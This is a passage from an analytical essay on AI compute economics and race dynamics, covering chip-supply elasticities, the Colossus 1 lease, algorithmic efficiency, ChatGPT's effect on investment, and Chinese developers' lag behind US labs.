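*t* = −ln(1 − *s*) / ln 3

For OpenAI, *s* is 0.109 and *t* is 0.105 years, or about five and a half weeks. Without the chips OpenAI used, the world would have had as much AI compute on December 31 as it actually had in late November. For all five developers together, *s* is 0.383 and *t* is 0.44 years, or a little over five months.

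Given the uncertainty in OpenAI's own figure, this could be anywhere from four to seven weeks. It would also be longer if the world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, projected that the stock would grow by a factor of only 2.25 a year, which would make OpenAI's share worth about seven and a half weeks.

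These are weeks of chip supply, not of AI progress. OpenAI used its chips for frontier work, while the average chip elsewhere might have been ranking videos. Among the five frontier developers, OpenAI had 28% of the compute. If frontier use quadruples each year, that share equals about three months of growth. The calculation also treats the tripling as independent of OpenAI, although OpenAI's success is part of the reason investors paid for so many chips.

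Suppose that without OpenAI none of its chips would have gone to frontier work, the case most favorable to the overhang argument. The pool of chips not used for frontier work would then have held 11.6 million units instead of 9.9 million, so OpenAI would have shrunk it by 15%. That pool can keep growing even as frontier developers gain share. If the world's stock tripled in 2026 and all five developers quadrupled their use, the pool would grow from 9.9 million to about 23.5 million within the year.

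### Where the chips go when one buyer withdraws

When a developer stops paying for its chips, the price of compute falls a little, so other buyers take more and chipmakers produce less. Economists describe each reaction with an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Let ε_s be the elasticity of supply and ε_d the elasticity of the other buyers' demand, both taken as positive.

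Suppose a fairly small buyer gives up *X* percent of the market, and the price falls by *p* percent. Production then falls by about ε_s*p* percent of the market, and other buyers' purchases rise by about ε_d*p* percent. The price stops falling when the two together account for everything the buyer gave up:

ε_s*p* + ε_d*p* = *X*

Other buyers therefore take up a fraction ε_d/(ε_s + ε_d) of the abandoned compute. The remaining ε_s/(ε_s + ε_d) is never produced.

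The result depends heavily on how long suppliers have to react. Over a few months, factories can barely change their output, so ε_s might be 0.1. With ε_d at 0.5, others take up 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Over several years, companies can build or cancel factories, so ε_s might be 2, and others take up 0.5/2.5, or 20%. These elasticities are illustrative and are not measurements of the chip market.

The offset rate *r* is smaller than either figure because it includes only compute that rivals would have put to frontier use. It excludes a chip that would have gone to a recommendation system, for example. Suppose rival frontier developers and all other users each take half of the compute that becomes available. OpenAI's 1.74 million units would then divide as follows:

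| What would have happened to the compute | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier developers use it (*r*) | 0.73 million (42%) | 0.17 million (10%) |
| It goes to other uses | 0.73 million (42%) | 0.17 million (10%) |
| Nobody produces it | 0.29 million (17%) | 1.39 million (80%) |

The first section assumed that the developer used chips that would have existed anyway. Here, as with the Ohio campus, only compute that would have gone to other uses counts as a reduction. In the short-run case, OpenAI adds 1.02 million units to frontier AI and takes 0.73 million out of the pool. In the long-run case, it adds 1.57 million and takes out 0.17 million. When suppliers have longer to respond, a developer's scaling accelerates AI more and reduces the overhang less. These figures exclude the data centers that investors and rivals build to repeat the developer's success.

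The even split is a guess. Rival frontier developers had about 31% of the compute that OpenAI didn't use, and if they took only that share of any newly available chips, the short-run offset rate would be 0.26. Since OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry and were short of capacity, their share of those chips was probably much higher. At 90%, the short-run offset rate would be 0.75, and very little compute would leave the pool.

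The market in 2025 and 2026 looked more like the short-run case. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. More spending couldn't quickly relieve them. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip Nvidia sells, rose by roughly 30%. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. Anthropic was also paying extra for capacity at short notice. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company's plans for a stock market listing put such purchases at $5 billion for a single quarter.

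A frontier developer would use up an overhang, if at all, by driving up the price of compute, which pushes buyers such as robotics startups and image generators out of the market and frees their chips for frontier work. But higher prices also give chipmakers a reason to expand, and the capacity installed in 2025 was already 2.7 times that installed in 2024. Early scaling can therefore reduce the overhang somewhat while rents are rising, but most of that effect is lost as new factories open.

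The formula treats compute as one product with one price, but buyers sign multi-year contracts and Nvidia has some choice about whom to supply first. It also leaves out rivals' strategy. A competitor might buy more because it sees a chance to take the lead, or relax because the leader has slowed down, and neither reaction depends much on the price of chips.

### Colossus 1 changes hands

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of rival developer xAI's two Memphis data centers. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. That is a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025, and the world was adding that much about every six days.

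Anthropic needed the chips because it had badly underestimated demand. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year but grew in the first quarter at a rate equivalent to eightyfold. SpaceX's reasons for the deal are less clear. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said his developers had already moved their training to the newer Colossus 2, in a post quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives a less flattering account, citing Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites. SpaceX's share prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*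 (2026).

The lease suggests that one company's restraint may not slow the field. xAI gave up a whole data center, and another frontier developer expected to be using all of it within a month. If xAI had given up the chips to slow AI down, it would have achieved almost nothing, because the offset rate for this block of compute was close to 1.

For Anthropic, the same lease is one of the best examples of a company using up spare compute. The building and chips already existed, their owner was using them poorly, and the lease required no new manufacturing. Even so, how much credit Anthropic deserves depends on what would have happened otherwise, and Google might have taken Colossus 1 if Anthropic had turned it down. Google also rents compute from SpaceX, and the two tenants together now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting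 AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

The rent may also pay for more chips. Anthropic initially agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. After later amendments, the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX meanwhile plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of Colossus 1. Musk might have built it anyway, but a tenant paying tens of billions of dollars a year makes the decision easier. If the rent is responsible for even a quarter of Colossus 2, it will add more compute than Anthropic took over at Colossus 1.

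The chips can also go back to SpaceX. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. Musk has said that SpaceX may reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI acts in ways that "harm humanity". If Anthropic stops using Colossus 1, it can't prevent xAI or anyone else from using it.

One lease isn't enough to estimate the offset rate for the whole market. SpaceX had an unusual amount of capacity it couldn't use well, and Anthropic was unusually desperate for more. Most compute is far harder to transfer between companies.

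### If two companies use most of the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which they start at 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Five more years of tripling would be extraordinary, since it would make the world's stock 243 times as large.

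At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers could in principle have expanded 2.6-fold by taking over everyone else's chips. If two companies held 80% of the world's AI compute, they could expand only 1.25-fold that way, so little hardware would be left for a sudden jump of the kind Altman worried about. People who favor early scaling could fairly say that the industry had used up most of that overhang, at least as a proportion of the total. In absolute terms, the remaining fifth would still be nearly fifty times as large as the entire stock at the start.

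A company with 40% of the world's compute would also matter much more, accounting for five or six months of growth instead of five or six weeks. If it withdrew, the other buyers would be too small to absorb as much of the compute it gave up. In the long-run example above, adjusted for a buyer of that size, they would take up 13% instead of 20%, and the rest would never be produced. The defense that others would scale anyway therefore gets weaker as a company grows.

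The source of further growth would change as well. As long as most chips belong to other users, frontier developers can expand by outbidding them, which reduces the overhang. Epoch AI points out that rapid growth at these companies doesn't yet require chip production to speed up. That will change once they use nearly all the chips. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would then need global spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise, the growth of frontier compute would have to slow.

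Even at high utilization, each company would have room to scale up, because it could move chips from serving users to research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. If a company with 40% of the world's stock did the same, the chips serving users would be about 20% of the world's stock, as much as everyone outside the two leaders holds.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

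Counting chips misses changes in what each chip can do. Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. As a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, he has seen training data that companies normally keep secret. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

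Performing 10²⁶ operations takes a surprisingly small share of the world's AI compute. At a third of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would do it in about two and a half weeks, and those chips are 0.6% of the compute that was running at the end of 2025. Many organizations outside the five frontier developers could assemble that much compute if they knew how to use it.

Developers can get more from a model by improving the training that follows pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens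 the behavior that worked.

When methods like these spread, they enlarge the overhang, and a small improvement is enough to cancel what a developer removes from the pool. Even in the most favorable case for OpenAI, an 18% improvement in what the other 9.9 million units can do would offset the 1.74 million it took out. In the short-run example with an even split, an improvement of about 7% would be enough, and in the long-run example, less than 2%.

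Developers try to keep their methods secret. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for the removal, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that competitors lack some of its methods and would benefit from them. If it can keep those methods secret for a year or two, its research adds to the overhang more slowly.

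Some methods also do little for people with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model at a time, might improve efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A university lab that learned the technique would gain almost nothing. This is less reassuring about overhangs, because the worry there is that somebody will bring together a great many chips, and they would then get the full gain.

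Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45, so doubling compute alone makes progress about 37% faster. The number of operations in a final training run therefore understates the compute needed to develop a new model, because it leaves out the earlier experiments.

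How a developer uses its chips matters as well as how many it has. Serving customers and running experiments both put chips to use, but experiments teach researchers more about better algorithms, which may later make everyone else's hardware more powerful. The overhang argument therefore favors serving customers, though frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to do both.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects algorithms to matter even more as AI takes over part of the research. He argued that progress could then speed up even if training runs hardly grew, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

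In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) drew a more alarming conclusion from the disclosure. Several proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring the largest clusters of chips, but if 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous much sooner than those proposals assume. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's figure applied only to "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have taken considerably more operations.

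## ChatGPT's release: how much did one company speed up the race?

AI companies react to their rivals' launches as well as to chip prices. The best-documented case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Google reorganized teams within a month to respond, and just over a year later Nvidia's data center sales had grown about fivefold. OpenAI clearly set off some of this, but people still disagree about how much would have happened anyway, and how soon.

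### From the launch to the chip boom

Google might well have released a chatbot first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind every modern large language model (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Before ChatGPT came out, the novelist Robin Sloan was testing a similar writing assistant from Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had been more cautious than OpenAI about who could use such tools.

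Less than a month after ChatGPT's launch, Google's management declared a "code red", according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved several teams to work on AI products. Google planned to unveil 20 new ones in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

On January 23, 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment in OpenAI and promised to build more supercomputers for OpenAI's research. Fortune (2023) put the sum at $10 billion. ChatGPT may have affected the terms of the deal more than the decision to invest, since companies rarely negotiate anything that large so quickly, and Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021.

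Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. On February 6 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and opened it to a group of testers. Pichai (2023) explained in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot the same month. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with more than a billion users. Fortune (2023) reported that on May 10 Google opened Bard to users in more than 180 countries and announced that it was ready to test AI in its search engine.

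Spending on chips rose too. Nvidia's data center sales grew from $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 to $18.4 billion in the same quarter a year later.

There is good evidence that Google was reacting to OpenAI in particular, but it is harder to tell how much this sped Google up. Bard's announcement was sudden, and earlier reports had speculated about a release in May. But according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*, nobody outside Google knows whether ChatGPT hurried the announcement. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the product was ready.

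In 2025 remarks quoted by Goldman, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He had a reason to make the gap sound small, since Google would rather seem to have been close behind. But he would have made the decision, so his account is the most direct testimony available about what Google would have done.

Google later put pressure on OpenAI in turn. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and delayed its advertising plans to put more resources into ChatGPT.

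### Christiano's defense of his research

ChatGPT owed part of its appeal to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought more ambitious alignment methods would need the same ingredients. Some people in AI safety told him this work had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous systems closer.

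In January 2023, two months after the launch, Christiano (2023) replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good examples. He expected RLHF to become more valuable as models improved, but that would also make it more certain that somebody would develop it. He also thought safety researchers usually contribute little to capabilities, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed up progress.

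Christiano then made an overhang argument. If nobody used RLHF, people would underestimate what AI systems could do for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He applied the same reasoning to scaling. He would much rather live in a world where training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion than one where it costs $1 billion, because in the second world a company able to raise $10 billion could scale up tenfold at once. Like AI Impacts, he thought safety researchers would benefit more from extra time late in the process than early on. He thought these effects would cancel "most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF, so he accepted that holding back would have gained a little time.

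The overhang Christiano described is a gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do. ChatGPT narrowed that gap in a few weeks, and investors responded by paying for chips. A launch can therefore reduce this overhang while adding to the induced buildout *g*, which may enlarge the overhang of computing power. Christiano's preference for expensive training runs depends on developers spending the money on frontier models.

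In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He considered even a week's acceleration a small harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that losing a week meant losing little of that work. That is a weaker excuse for a company in late 2022, when many more people were working on the problem, and Christiano didn't offer it as one. He wrote that it would be reasonable to call the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

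### Would another company have built it?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020. He argued that other companies had had plenty of time to develop the technique, yet the only one with its own RLHF operation was Anthropic, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI. He wanted to see a team without ties to OpenAI develop RLHF before he would believe it was inevitable.

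Christiano answered that OpenAI had trained two versions of GPT-3.5, one with RLHF and one without, and the difference between them was modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had turned the model into a conversational assistant and made it easy to use, and because the public had missed most of the progress since GPT-3. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he expected that Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka found this unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialization.

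A few weeks later Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next best method. He called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself a lot and some earlier models trained without RLHF didn't. Habryka granted that poor data might be the explanation but remained skeptical.

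A third participant suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a chatbot's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. This would fit Google's behavior, since Pichai said that in 2022 its chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. With so much reputation at risk, a company's decision to launch at all could depend on preventing bad answers. But Google released Bard only a few months later, with its reputation at the same risk, so competition evidently made it willing to tolerate more problems.

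### Ten billion dollars in weeks

Habryka's main estimate was that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He argued that OpenAI's existence, the success of transformers, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's decision not to scale up aggressively had also affected investment. If each were credited with an effect this large, the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained.

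He asked Habryka how large total AI investment would be in 2023. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, counting both new companies and spending inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and which products took off, and that products accounted for half of the variation. That put the variation due to products at $50–125 billion, so ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of it. He thought this was plausible for the most successful AI product ever.

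The $10 billion was only a 2–5% increase on such a large total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Including other effects, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Christiano didn't derive his figures, but a simple calculation gives similar ones. If an increase permanently raises investment by a fraction *x*, and investment multiplies by *G* each year, investment reaches any given level earlier by

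ln(1 + *x*) / ln *G* years

With investment doubling every year, an extra 2% puts it one and a half weeks ahead of schedule, and an extra 5% a little under four weeks. Research should move ahead by less, because money can't quickly produce experienced researchers. If the increase lasts only one year, it pays for an extra 2–5% of a year's work, or one to two and a half weeks at that year's pace. A much larger industry could later do the same work in days.

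The two men agreed on the money, so the gap comes from what they thought it would do:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Added investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | $200–500 billion |
| Effect of an added dollar, compared with an average one | about the same | 3–5 times as large |
| Effect of a fiercer race | some further acceleration | a small chance of a very large effect |
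| AGI arrives earlier by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The third row accounts for most of the difference. Habryka expected much of the new money to go directly toward AGI, whereas his total included a lot of ordinary business software. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's multiplier of three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Most of the remaining difference comes from the chance that ChatGPT had a huge effect on competition. Neither man had data for any of this, and Habryka called his multiplier a guess.

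The size of the total matters for the same reason. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure was far too high, because big technology companies couldn't hire people fast enough to spend that much, and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies together. The same $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, which by the formula above would put investment almost 14 weeks ahead. ChatGPT looks much more important when the increase is divided by frontier spending alone than when it is divided by all AI spending.

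Under this formula, a launch also saves less time if the field was already growing quickly. If investment had been growing by only 25% a year, the 2–5% increase would have put it about 5 to 11 weeks ahead.

### What the boom says about the estimates

Nvidia's data center sales were about $15 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and $47.5 billion in the next one. If ChatGPT caused a third of that increase, it added nearly $11 billion to a single supplier's sales. The $10 billion that Christiano had at first called unreasonable now looks modest. Investment also didn't fall back after a year, so his estimate of less than a week, which assumed a temporary increase, no longer applies.

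But a launch can raise a quarter's sales by billions of dollars even if it only makes a boom start earlier. Christiano expected people to notice how good AI had become when GPT-4 came out, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the same boom had started with GPT-4 instead, every purchase would have happened 15 weeks later. Given how fast Nvidia's sales were growing, its data center sales in the quarter that ended in January 2024 would then have been about $11.6 billion instead of $18.4 billion.

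This is why Christiano wanted to ask "how many dollars of investment how far forward in time". In this scenario, ChatGPT could have brought AGI forward by about 15 weeks at most, since researchers would have kept working while investors waited. That is also near the top of Habryka's range. Both estimates are compatible with roughly the same account, in which ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by months and AGI by weeks.

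The scenario assumes that GPT-4 would have had the same effect without ChatGPT before it. If the free, simple chat interface was what caught people's attention, as Christiano himself argued, a stronger model sold mainly to software developers might have caused much less excitement. The boom would then have started only when somebody else released a popular chatbot. Google could have done so within months, if Pichai is right, but without a competitor it would have had less reason to hurry.

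Habryka worried more about who had joined the race than about the number of weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leaders of the AI labs, and feared that regulation would be much harder once both were committed. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors more than them, and that a sudden wave of impressive AI might make the public support regulation. On this view, an early shock helps governments as well as developers, so it again matters whether a launch hastens an event or causes it. If Google would have joined in the summer of 2023 anyway, ChatGPT left the world a few months less to agree on rules, but if Google would otherwise have stayed cautious for years, ChatGPT added a major competitor to the race.

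### "Others would have done it anyway"

The same disagreement came up in June 2023 under *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2023) argued that a successful but careful AI company could do a lot of good. He wrote that such a company needn't speed up AI much if it released nothing more advanced than what others had already released. He rejected the complaint that joining the industry makes a person part of the problem, arguing that most people working to advance AI don't care about its existential risks and wouldn't stop if the careful ones did. He disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic and owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

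A commenter distrusted any argument that "others would have done this bad thing anyway". The commenter wrote that such arguments assume too much certainty about what others would have done because they leave out second-order effects. Another major company shows investors that newcomers can compete, which leads more investors to fund competitors, and it also puts pressure on the leader. In the spring of 2023, only OpenAI and Anthropic had released top-quality systems, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken longer over its next product. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over nine months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

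Karnofsky thought this was far too much. Releasing a product three months early doesn't bring transformative AI three months closer. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but released GPT-4 on the same date, research would have continued in the meantime. The leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned as much. Holding ChatGPT back would also have delayed attention from policymakers, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down.

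Karnofsky described two simple models of investment. In the first, ChatGPT generated as much excitement as investors could act on, and after that only time limited how fast money and people could arrive. Delaying ChatGPT by three months would then have delayed the whole inflow by three months. In the second, investment depends on how capable the best available AI is, so the inflow would have caught up as soon as GPT-4 appeared, and ChatGPT's release date would have mattered very little. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

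The commenter countered that three months was a minimum, because early investment pays for more chips and attracts more researchers, who then produce better AI that speeds up research further. Karnofsky didn't see how. If each step was going to happen anyway and happens three months earlier, the result also arrives only three months earlier. He is right about that case, but the commenter's argument works only if at least one step would otherwise have happened much later or not at all, such as the entry of a competitor that nobody would have financed without an example to follow.

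Karnofsky conceded that in mid-2022 he had been more negative about starting a careful AI company, because he worried that it would speed up the race. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and one more company seemed likely to add much less acceleration. On this account, OpenAI's launch made the excuse that others would do it anyway more accurate. Companies that joined later could use that excuse with some justification, but OpenAI can't cite the behavior of rivals it provoked, only what they were planning before November 30, 2022.

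Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he believes that little would change if safety-minded people withdrew, because many developers either don't believe in the risks or accept them. This amounts to claiming that *r* is close to 1 in a field with several committed competitors. The claim applies much less to 2022, when Google had comparable technology and wasn't letting most people use it.

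For a short time *r* may even have been negative. If Google was waiting partly because nobody had forced it to act, OpenAI's restraint would have led Google to hold back too, and the field would have slowed by more than OpenAI's own contribution. After a few months Google would probably have launched anyway, and *r* would have risen toward 1. In the chip market, by contrast, *r* falls over time because factories adjust their output. A company that held back in 2022 might have delayed its rivals' launches by a few months and slowed growth in the total supply of chips over several years.

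Nobody can measure *r* from these events. Google's quick response suggests both that it was nearly ready to launch and that it would have waited longer if nobody had pushed it. Both can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about OpenAI's influence, and nobody can rerun 2023 without ChatGPT to see which effect was larger. Dividing up the credit doesn't help either. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post gave the example of two founders who each would never have started their company without the other. Each can truthfully claim the company's entire impact, so their claims add up to twice the actual impact. ChatGPT, Microsoft's money and Google's transformer may all have been necessary for the boom in the same way.

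Google's internal launch plans from the fall of 2022 could help estimate the speedup in the first few months, by showing whether Pichai's "few months" was a real schedule or only a hope. But no company wrote a plan for how much investors would spend in 2024 if nobody released a popular chatbot. Later launches are a poor substitute for a comparison without ChatGPT, because every developer had already seen what it did for OpenAI.

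## Chinese developers and distillation: would rivals have advanced anyway?

Google could respond to ChatGPT within weeks because it already had a comparable model. Most developers are further behind, and their progress may depend more on what the leaders do. Chinese companies are the most important example, and Americans who defend fast scaling often cite them. If these companies would advance at the same pace whatever OpenAI or Anthropic did, restraint by one company would achieve little. But if they advance largely by copying the leaders, that restraint would slow them too.

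### DeepSeek's R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before answering). The full version followed on December 5. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek reported both models' scores on eleven benchmarks (standard tests), and o1 did better on six, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025).

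DeepSeek needed surprisingly little compute to build R1. It trained V3, the underlying model, for about 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections, made for China to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI estimates that this training cost about $5.3 million at rental prices, and that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost roughly $1 million more. Neither figure includes salaries or experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total and, speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many.

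The method was also simple. DeepSeek gave V3 problems with answers that a program could check, had it write many attempts at each, and trained it to make the better-than-average attempts more likely. This reinforcement learning produced a model that reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the remedy: training on a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, training on a broader set of examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

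Many people called R1's release a Sputnik moment for American AI, according to Just Security. A company with restricted chips and a modest training budget had come close to matching the leader's newest kind of model within months, and had then explained how it did so. If OpenAI had stopped work that January, anyone could still have built on R1, so no single company seemed to control the pace of AI development.

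Later tests suggested that R1 had not fully matched o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither R1 nor its May 2025 update caught up with o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of tests and found that the May update did close the gap, eight and a half months after OpenAI's preview.

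It is also unclear how much R1 depended on o1. OpenAI had kept o1's full reasoning secret, so DeepSeek couldn't simply train on it. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm months before o1 appeared, and Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major AI developer was publishing research on letting models think for longer. DeepSeek might therefore have built something like R1 anyway. But o1 showed that the approach was worth a large investment. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after one man showed it was possible. Similarly, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although DeepMind had revealed little about how it worked.

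### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the older closed one.

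The gap in scores was 8 index points. By Epoch AI's count, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at that rate.

Another reason four months is probably too low is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

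Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of website coding but did much worse in joint tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Some observers thought the gap had already closed, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the launch as the end of the American lead.

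Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. A fairly steady lag could mean that Chinese companies copy everything after a delay, or that they started later and work independently at the same speed.

Followers must have sped up when the leaders did after o1. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 index points a year, so a follower that had kept to the old approach would have fallen about 13 points further behind the frontier between September 2024 and May 2026, but the whole gap was only 8 points. The followers may have learned from o1 that reasoning worked, or reached the same idea through their own research.

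### Training on a stronger model's answers

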